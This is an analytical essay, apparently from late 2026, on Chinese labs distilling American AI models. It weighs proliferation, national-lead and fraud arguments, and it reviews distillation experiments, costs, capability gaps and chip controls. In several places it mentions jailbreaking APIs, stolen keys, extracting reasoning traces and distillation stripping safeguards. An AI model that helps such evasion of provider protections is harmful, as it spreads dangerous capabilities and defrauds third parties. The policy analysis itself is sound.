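Part of the danger already exists, because a Chinese model can exploit software flaws. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI models, quotes results from tests by Anthropic's security researchers. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, while the earlier GLM-5.2 never succeeded. The tests don't show that Zhipu got this ability from Claude.

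**The national lead** argument is about which country has the best models:

1. An American lead in AI protects the security of the United States and its allies.
2. Unauthorised distillation shrinks that lead materially.
3. Controls on chip exports cannot make up the loss.

Anthropic, the White House, the three agencies, CNAS and SCSP all make some version of this argument. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation adds that reasoning is the most valuable capability to copy, because it is the most expensive to build and the one in which American labs lead most clearly. The argument concerns American security, so a reader in Beijing has no reason to accept its conclusion. It also applies better to some companies than to others, since SCSP found documented state use or research involving DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models but only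 indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on a rival's answers mainly helps a lab catch up, not overtake, although catching up can make it easier to overtake later. How serious the security concern is depends on whether the technique helps labs with few chips much more than labs with many. If it helps both equally, both improve, but a lab with ten times the computing power keeps that advantage.

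Anthropic's position on chips complicates the third premise. The company says distillation undermines export controls, but also that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit it. To the extent that this is true, tighter controls could make up some of the loss. CNAS instead emphasises that American data centres produce the answers, which leaves Chinese labs' scarce chips free for other work.

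**Unlawful means** is the simplest argument, and it doesn't depend on what the student model learns:

1. The campaigns depend on fraud, such as false accounts and stolen API keys.
2. The fraud injures third parties, including the owners of the keys and people whose conversations the proxy services sell.

SCSP comes close to this argument when it writes that "the key distinction is authorization". But a lab that deceives Anthropic with a false name harms only Anthropic, so the argument needs evidence of harm to other people. It also matters how much of the fraud distillers fund, because the fraud would continue after the distillation stopped if other customers kept the proxy services in business.

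### Which premises the critics reject

Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that Chinese labs would soon have had the capability even without distillation. He works at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils from other models. American labs pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, he says, and Chinese labs could do the same with Chinese experts, but they prefer distillation because it is far cheaper. He also points out that DeepSeek trained one version of its reasoning model by reinforcement learning alone, with no example reasoning to start from, and that this worked, though less efficiently.

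Kevin Xu, in Interconnected, likewise expects a cut-off to be a "temporary setback". One Chinese team told Xu's group that the local data vendors it had tried were poor, but Xu thinks demand would create better ones. CNAS treats the weakness of China's data industry as evidence that the labs depend on distillation. Both could be right, since a lab may depend on distillation now and be able to replace it later. The main question is how long that would take, and neither Beren nor Xu gives a figure. A six-month delay could be valuable if software companies used it to fix flaws that a new model would exploit, but it would matter much less in a competition that lasts for decades.

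Nathan Lambert accepts that the American lead matters, and in Interconnects he calls it important to stop Chinese labs from jailbreaking APIs. But he doubts that distillation shrinks the lead by much. In *How distillation is used today*, he says distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows, and that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. He makes an exception for fields that are new to a lab and in which American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics. That exception could matter for security, because a dangerous field might also be new to the lab.

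Xu has suggested that letting some distillation continue might help the United States by keeping Chinese labs dependent on a shortcut. But a US official told Reuters that the government considers large-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne.

The White House memo acknowledges that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. If a distilled model surpasses the original, it is more dangerous than the memo implies, but its developer must have got the extra ability from somewhere other than copying.

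Bahrad Sokhansanj questions the first three premises of the proliferation argument without denying them. Sokhansanj wants the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models would provide the same uplift. Until that study is done, Sokhansanj favours restraint, except towards fraudulent access. CNAS, by contrast, argues that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information". They disagree partly about who should bear the burden of proof, which more research on models won't settle.

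On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in Global Times. In the same article, Liu Wei, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, accused Washington of forcing a connection between companies' work and the Chinese military.

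Fudan University says distillation can't replace innovations such as DeepSeek's more efficient model designs. That is right, because a chatbot's answers don't reveal how its developers built it. But the university also expects American restrictions to cause a short-term shortage of high-quality synthetic data, which suggests that distillation is quite valuable to Chinese labs.

### The same answers in other hands

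To separate these concerns, suppose an American university had collected the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, under its own name and at full price, and trained the same model on them. Without permission, it would still have broken Anthropic's terms. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Willison, 2026) quotes a proposal by the technology analyst Ben Thompson to ban terms of service that forbid distillation, at least by American companies. If such a law also covered universities, even that objection would disappear.

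The university has not defrauded anyone, and the capability stays in the United States. Proliferation is still a worry, because the model can do the same things as Alibaba's and has no better safeguards. If the university published the weights, criminals and Alibaba could download them. Someone who objects to Alibaba's model but not to the university's is worried mainly about China rather than dangerous models in general.

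If Anthropic sold Claude in China and Alibaba bought the exchanges under its own name, there would be no fraud, but the proliferation and national lead arguments would be as strong as before. CNAS defines adversarial distillation as requiring "unauthorized access", so its definition would exclude an authorised sale, even though the Chinese military could use the resulting model in the same ways. Authorisation still has some practical security value, because a seller that knows who its customer is can watch what the customer collects and stop selling.

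In the last case, a Chinese lab collects the answers through proxy services but trains its model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably than Claude does. It keeps the weights on its own servers. The harm from fraud is unchanged. The danger from ordinary users falls, and the public might be safer if people switched to this model from one with weaker safeguards. But the lab's safeguards restrict only its customers, and the lab could run the model without them for the Chinese military. The national lead argument therefore applies almost as strongly.

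A lab's idea of a safe answer may also differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

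## How much capability the collected answers carry over

Distillation can spread a dangerous capability only if the student gains real ability from the teacher's answers. In 2023, the best evidence suggested that it gained very little. But developers later began training on reasoning traces, which produce large gains in mathematics, science and programming, at least for students that start far behind their teachers.

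### Style without ability

Alpaca's makers judged it about level with the OpenAI model whose answers it was trained on. Two months later, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models were as good as they looked. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

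The student models did badly on tests with definite right answers. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual answers, a LLaMA model with seven billion weights scored 17 before training on ChatGPT's answers and 10 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students didn't improve at programming or general knowledge either. They did pick up ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did too in 81% of cases, up from 13% before training, and nearly all its answers sounded authoritative. This manner may explain part of the fall on Natural Questions, because the test requires an exact match, which a chatty answer can miss.

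Training on a narrow subject worked better. After training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, the same model's score rose from 17 to 22. A larger model with 13 billion weights rose from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of its gap with ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, so a stronger base model (the pre-trained model that fine-tuning starts from) matters more than extra answers. The narrow result is more worrying for security, though, because someone who wants a single dangerous ability doesn't need to copy the whole chatbot.

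### What reasoning traces changed

ChatGPT in 2023 gave only finished answers, but DeepSeek's R1 also writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek tested how much of R1's ability smaller models could gain from training on its output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company generated 800,000 samples with R1 and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them, without reinforcement learning. It also trained another model, of the same size and family as one of the six, by reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these models solved in a single attempt.

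| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's answers | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

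The most useful comparison is between the two Qwen 32B models. The one trained on R1's answers scored almost 26 points higher in mathematics than the one trained without a teacher, even though DeepSeek gave the second model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This is a slightly unfair test of the two training methods, because R1's answers benefit from all the computation DeepSeek used on a model about twenty times larger. It suits the question here, though, because an unauthorised distiller also benefits from another developer's computation. The main difference is that DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, while a lab that wants Claude's must first extract it.

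A trace helps because it shows the student how to work through a problem, including where to check a step, notice a mistake and start again. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o used 711 and solved 24.7%. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the difference, because when DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Jiang's experiment also fits the idea that the student learns from the working, since removing it from the teacher's answers cut the student's mathematics score by more than half.

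The gains are uneven. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but was well behind it in science and programming. A model that small can learn to reason for longer, but it can store little of the knowledge that graduate-level science questions require.

Other researchers have since obtained similar results with better data. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out which questions, teacher models and filters work best. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, again without reinforcement learning, raised the model's average over 12 tests from 24.0 to 55.3. Its score on the 2025 AIME, which they had kept out of their earlier experiments, rose from 8.0 to 53.3.

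The model improved on every test except a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Its score there fell from 12.7 to 10.2, but both scores are so low that they could have come from guessing. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with the 2023 finding that fine-tuning adds little knowledge.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. DeepSeek reports 49.1 on GPQA Diamond for its distilled Qwen 7B model, but Guha and colleagues measured 33.2 for the same model. Comparisons within one paper, such as the one between the two Qwen 32B models, are more reliable.

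### Gains in subjects the answers barely mention

In September 2026, Anthropic went much further, saying its own research had found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". Its explanation is that general reasoning ability improves performance on nearly every task. If this is right, refusing questions about viruses and malware wouldn't prevent the transfer, because answers about algebra and ordinary programming would be enough.

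Anthropic's report gives this finding in one sentence, without naming the student model or giving the number of exchanges, the tests or the scores. It also doesn't compare the student with one trained on an open-weight model's answers, so readers can't tell whether Claude in particular was responsible. The phrase "can help achieve" could describe a large effect or a very small one.

The OpenThoughts experiments make the general idea plausible. To compare teachers, Guha and colleagues trained the same student model on about 31,600 answers from a single subject. The table shows the student's average scores when the teacher was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The averages for the untrained student are calculated from its scores on the individual tests.

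| Training data | Programming | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 46.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming answers only | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics answers only | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 |

Reasoning ability spreads to some subjects that the training data leave out, but not to all of them. Training on mathematics answers alone raised the student's science score by 24 points. One of the two science tests also contains mathematics problems, which may explain part of the gain, but programming answers also raised the science score, by 15 points. Mathematics answers made the student worse at programming, however.

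Anthropic's claim is more believable for cybersecurity than for biology. Finding and exploiting a software flaw takes long, careful reasoning about code, which is close to what the campaigns collected. Making a biological weapon also takes specialist facts and practical laboratory knowledge. A student model that didn't learn these in pre-training is unlikely to get them from answers about other subjects, though better reasoning might help it use what it did learn more effectively.

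In the best-documented cybersecurity case, Zhipu deliberately tried to copy another model's hacking skill. According to Anthropic, Zhipu turned public datasets of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises before it released GLM-5.3. It then collected solutions from another American lab's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. GLM-5.3 later succeeded in some of Anthropic's hacking trials, whereas GLM-5.2 had failed all of them. The timing suggests that the solutions helped. But Zhipu probably changed other things between the two versions, and it could have used the same exercises for reinforcement learning without another model's solutions.

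### A head start

Some AI researchers think the collected answers mainly give a student model a good start. In reinforcement learning, a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Fine-tuning on a teacher's worked solutions lets it start solving problems, and reinforcement learning then produces most of its final ability. A lab without a teacher could have its model try each problem many times and train it on the few attempts that work, but this would take more computation.

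R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, is good evidence for this view. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the 79.8% that R1 reached after a longer, multi-stage process. R1-Zero's answers mixed languages and were hard to read, and DeepSeek used a few thousand examples of clear reasoning to begin fixing that.

DeepSeek had been accused of copying OpenAI's reasoning, so it had an interest in showing it didn't need to. Its paper acknowledges that the web pages in R1-Zero's pre-training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To rule out help from leaked reasoning traces, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, that model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned in the ordinary way.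 The method works without a teacher's traces, but this much smaller model gained far less from it than R1-Zero did.

Reinforcement learning also needs a strong base model. DeepSeek first tried it on models of 7 and 16 billion weights, which did not improve meaningfully on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A teacher's answers are therefore most valuable to developers who can't afford reinforcement learning on a large model, and more of a convenience for a company such as Alibaba. This matters for proliferation because the developers who gain most from distillation may be smaller and less visible than the ones Anthropic has named.

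A strong base model helps with distillation too. After training on the same 800,000 answers from R1, a student with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on the AIME and one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. A developer can download a base model of that size for free, but building one that competes with the frontier takes far more money and computation.

Lambert thinks distillation is losing importance because of how labs now use the answers. In his August 2026 account, they fine-tune on good answers to about a million prompts, then generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. He also thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning traces, so the benefit depends heavily on whether a lab can extract them. Lambert builds such models himself, but this is his judgement, and he doesn't measure how much the answers contribute.

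The OpenThoughts results only partly support him. Two groups applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B model, which raised its average over the 12 tests from 42.9 to 52.9 in one case and 51.6 in the other. But the OpenThoughts student reached 55.3 with fine-tuning alone. At this size, a better set of answers improved the average at least as much as reinforcement learning did. This may not hold for frontier models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning than either group did.

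A rival's chatbot can also help with reinforcement learning, where the difficult parts are building varied practice tasks and checking the results reliably. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its practice environments, and that Xiaomi used it to reconstruct developers' working environments from saved conversations. If so, estimates based only on imitation leave out part of what the labs gained.

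Others expect a larger effect. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, published on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote that distillation has a "plausibly significant influence" on Chinese models' capabilities. They focus on it partly because they think it is easier to fix than other sources of American help, such as smuggled chips. Their view, like Lambert's, is a judgement. The experiments can't settle the disagreement because the student models in them began far behind their teachers, whereas Alibaba and Moonshot train models that are already good at reasoning. The two companies' gains from Claude's answers are probably smaller than those in the OpenThoughts tables, but nobody outside the companies knows how much smaller.

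### Choosing a teacher, and passing it

The OpenThoughts experiments support Lambert's point that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on a programming test and by 23 on a science test, yet students trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better on average. After training on programming answers from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the student's programming score fell from 17.3 to 0.5.

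Two studies from 2026 found similar variation. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, two teachers of the same size, one of them a reasoning model, each taught a very small Qwen model to write summaries and other structured text from 401 articles. The reasoning model's students wrote better summaries than the untrained Qwen model, but the other teacher's students did not. The reasoning model was one of those that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the ability had passed through two rounds of copying. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* found that distillation usually helped but made some students worse at certain logic tasks, and that a stronger teacher didn't reliably prevent this.

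QwQ-32B is an open-weight model, so anyone can use it as a teacher without an account. Having the weights also allows the method in Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models*, where the student writes an answer and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, and it usually works better than imitating the teacher's text. Claude's customers can't do this because they don't receive those probabilities. Lambert says labs increasingly depend on a version of this method with several teachers, which makes text from a closed model less important than it was.

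Surpassing the teacher by imitation alone is difficult, because training pulls the student towards the teacher's own performance, including its errors. None of R1's six students matched it on any of the three tests in the first table. A distiller can do somewhat better by asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only the correct answers. R1 solves 79.8% of AIME problems in one attempt, but it solves 90% at least once in 64 attempts. If a distiller collected 64 attempts at each of a set of similar problems, it would have correct solutions to many that R1 usually gets wrong.

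The student model would still have no correct answers to learn from for the remaining 10%. *PROOF-Gen* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh) notes that each round of collecting and filtering leaves the same hard cases unsolved, because developers discard the teacher's failures. To solve them, a developer needs reinforcement learning, a better base model or another teacher. Distillation is therefore a poor way to create a dangerous capability that no existing model has, though it is a much better way to give more people one that already exists.

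### What ten million exchanges would cost

The cost of collecting answers depends on their length and the provider's prices. Assume that a leading model costs $5 per million tokens of prompt and $25 per million tokens of answer, including reasoning. With the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that Lambert assumed in Interconnects, a fifth of them in the prompt, the bill is:

| Exchanges | At 10,000 tokens each (21 cents) | At 25,000 tokens each (52.5 cents) |
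|---|---|---|
| 800,000, as in DeepSeek's experiment | $170,000 | $420,000 |
| 10 million | $2.1 million | $5.3 million |
| 151 million, as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba | $32 million | $79 million |

A coding agent's exchanges have longer prompts because the software resends the earlier conversation with every request. An exchange with 20,000 tokens of prompt and 5,000 of answer would cost 22.5 cents, which is still within the range. A lab that goes through a proxy service using stolen cards or keys could pay much less.

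Ten million exchanges would therefore cost a few million dollars, which is very little for a large AI company. Even a small start-up could afford 800,000 exchanges. If experts charged $50 for each worked solution, 800,000 solutions would cost $40 million, roughly 100 to 240 times as much as the same number of chatbot exchanges. These figures exclude pre-training, reinforcement learning and engineers' salaries, which together cost a frontier developer far more than the answers.

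### Why the number of exchanges is a poor measure

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 190 times DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, but that does not mean Qwen gained 190 times as much capability, or even that Alibaba had 190 times as much useful data.

If all of Alibaba's exchanges came from coding agents and each task took 50 of them, they would cover about 3 million tasks. Ta and colleagues report that teacher models failed 57% of their attempts on τ²-bench, a test of how well models use software tools. At that failure rate, Alibaba would have about 1.3 million successful examples, which is 1.6 times DeepSeek's total, far below 190 times. The comparison is still rough because each example would be much longer than a typical mathematics solution.

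The choice of questions matters at least as much as the number of answers. Guha and colleagues compared sources of programming questions, using the same teacher and 31,600 examples each time. The student's average over eight tests ranged from 21.6 with the worst source to 38.8 with the best. Without this training it would have averaged about 31, so training on the worst set lowered its score. Between the second and third versions of the dataset, the number of examples grew from 1 million to 1.2 million, but the student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 38.7 to 53.3, mostly because of better questions and a better teacher.

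Repeated questions also inflate the totals. The 1.2 million OpenThoughts examples include 16 answers to each question, so they cover only about 75,000 questions, but a company counting exchanges would count all 1.2 million. Lambert says that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part of building such a dataset, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how good the prompts were.

Volume matters when everything else stays the same. The OpenThoughts student models improved steadily as the dataset grew from 316 examples to 31,600. A very large campaign also gives a lab more chances to discover which answers help. But a few hundred thousand well-chosen exchanges could help more than many millions of routine ones. Xiaomi's campaign, the smallest for which Anthropic gave a total in September, was therefore not necessarily the least useful.

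A student model's resemblance to its teacher may show that one influenced the other, but it doesn't show that the student became more capable. Gudibande's student models sounded more like ChatGPT as they trained on more of its conversations, but their scores on some tests fell. Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on text in which Claude names itself. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, compared models' answers and their statements about their own identity, and found strong signs of distillation in most well-known models, except Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

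## Whether the practice narrows the American lead over China

According to the national lead argument, unauthorised distillation is a security concern because it shrinks an American lead that protects the United States and its allies. Laboratory experiments on much weaker student models can't show how much it shrinks that lead. Both sides therefore rely on indirect evidence: how the gap between Chinese and American models has changed, and what happened when American companies made their models harder to copy.

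### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lead convert test scores into time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched a given open-weight model's score on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

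The gap between open-weight and closed models differs somewhat from the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. Moonshot had also offered K3.1 Pro through its API since 23 October, and measured from that date the Chinese lag was about 52 days. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, their real lead is longer than these figures.

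The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average. In May 2026, it estimated that the average lag since January was four months.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short hacking tasks, but on longer attacks against simulated networks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests a gap of about five months, since Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June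 and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

Raw scores can make the same gap look much larger. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint American and British test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. When models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can produce a difference that large.

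Chinese models also tend to do worse on tests their developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Distillation may be part of the reason. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and that such models do worse in general.

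| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Average, October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 | Barry |
| Cybersecurity | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | About 5 | AISI |

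### How much of the narrowing distillation explains

The American official who spoke to Reuters said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, and say it significantly shortens development and cuts its cost. The two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne.

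The official's claim differs slightly from the agencies', because a company can build its strategy around distillation and still make most of its progress by other means.

The official's claim doesn't fit the dates well. The American lead that SCSP describes had already fallen from about 26 points to 3 by January 2025. The agencies say the campaigns they describe have been going on "since at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing came before them. Chinese labs may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, but the official would need evidence of that.

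After widening to about 9 points, the lead narrowed again to 5, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. This second narrowing is better evidence for the official's view because it coincided with the largest campaigns Anthropic has reported. But it depends on a single pair of models, and K3's maker, Moonshot, was not the heaviest distiller. Anthropic attributes more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba. Even SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, warns that "convergence does not establish causation."

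A stronger version of the official's claim is that distillation keeps the American lead from growing. American companies have far more computing power, so one might expect them to pull steadily ahead. If distillation prevents this, it has a large effect even when the gap stays at three or four months. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It guesses that distillation lets a lab reach a given level of ability with several times less computation. If distillation reduced the computation needed by a factor of three, a tenfold disadvantage in computing would be equivalent to one of a little over threefold.

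There is little evidence for that guess, as Epoch AI acknowledges. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Ai2 trained it, so the sixfold reduction in tokens is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

Other causes matter too. Chinese labs have invented more efficient methods, including DeepSeek's techniques for reducing the memory a model needs and for cheaper reinforcement learning. They also learn from American ideas without copying any answers. OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, showed other labs that the approach could work, which was part of what they needed. Several built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computation.

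Moonshot credits K3's improvement to its own design, according to She Zongming's (2026) commentary on the Chinese site iFeng, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("Chinese models have been quiet for two months. Has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"). The design includes a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, and new ways for the model to refer back to earlier text. Moonshot could not have got these from Claude's answers. But a better design helps a model learn more from its training data, wherever the data came from, so Moonshot could have designed K3 itself and also trained it on Claude's answers.

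K3 also depended on American chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips in data centres outside China were decisive for K3's development. If K3 needed rented chips, a good design and a large base model, and Claude's answers improved it further, there may be no single "main reason" for its success. An estimate of how much later Moonshot would have reached the same level without those answers would be more useful, but nobody has published one.

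### DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges

Sokhansanj argued in July 2026 that DeepSeek did well with only about 150,000 exchanges, the number Anthropic had reported in February. If so few answers were enough, distillation could hardly be the main source of DeepSeek's ability. But Anthropic later attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges in July to DeepSeek.

The new figure weakens the argument less than it might seem to. DeepSeek released its V4 model before that campaign, so the July exchanges can't explain how good V4 was. Some of the exchanges were also requests from DeepSeek's own customers, which it may not have used for training.

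The argument had other weaknesses from the start. The count of 150,000 exchanges excluded any that Anthropic had missed and everything sent to OpenAI. The OpenThoughts experiments also showed that a small number of well-chosen answers can have a large effect. The July campaign shows that DeepSeek thought many more of Claude's answers were worth having, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had little use for them.

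### What happened when the defences improved

The nearest thing to a natural experiment came in the second half of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to distil. For about two months after K3's release, Chinese companies released smaller, cheaper models but no new flagships, while American companies released several. She Zongming writes that many people in China took the lack of new flagships as confirmation that the country's models depended on distillation.

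On 23 October, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all with 53. According to She Zongming, the release is the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation.

K3.1 Pro is a good counterexample to that extreme theory but provides little evidence about more moderate ones. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot built it on the same base as K3 and mainly added much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot could also use answers it had collected before the defences improved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this is part of distillation's appeal, because an American model needs to answer a hard question only once and the Chinese team can keep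 the answer. K3.1 Pro therefore shows that a lab can make good progress for three months with less access to new answers, which is much easier than making progress without ever having had any.

Zhipu seems to have had more trouble. It missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work as well. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that the company then switched to those models.

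This is the best evidence so far that distillation affects how quickly Chinese labs can release models. It comes from people with inside knowledge, and the delay itself is public. But the sources are only one or two anonymous people, and a lab that is late with a product may prefer to blame American restrictions. The delay could also easily have ordinary engineering causes, because Zhipu designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November as a stopgap.

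New American restrictions on computing make later delays even harder to interpret. Since 19 November, foreign data centres have needed a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The rule came too late to account for most of the work Zhipu failed to finish by November. But Chinese labs have since faced both the rule and the safeguards, so comparing their models from before and after that date can't separate the effects of the two.

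The reported delays give a rough idea of the relative size of the two effects. Before the rule, Zhipu hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, about a month late. Reuters' source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. If these accounts are right, losing chips would delay Chinese labs by several months, while the safeguards have helped delay one model by about a month. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Moonshot's figure assumes a complete loss of access to chips abroad, whereas labs can still distil other American models.

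The next year may provide better evidence, because Moonshot trains its models on computers it rents abroad, while Zhipu has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. If Moonshot falls much further behind than Zhipu, chips will look like the more important constraint. If both slow down by a similar amount, the safeguards will be the more likely cause, though Zhipu expects the new rule to affect it too.

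### What distillation does to chip controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to limit Chinese developers' computing power. Distillation gets around part of this restriction. An American company uses its own chips to train Claude or GPT and to answer each question. A Chinese lab that collects the answers gets the results of that computation without owning the chips.

The lab still needs chips for almost everything else. Fine-tuning on the collected answers takes fairly little computation, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Pre-training a base model, running reinforcement learning and doing experiments to find out which methods work all take far more. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on these experiments than on their final training runs. A company also needs chips to serve its customers once the model is finished.

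Distillation therefore makes a Chinese lab's chips more productive, and the lab benefits most if it has a lot of them. This weakens export controls without making them useless. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If distillation made China's share three times as productive, China would still have less than half of America's effective computing power. That assumption is generous to China, because the savings in training don't extend to the other work labs do with their chips.

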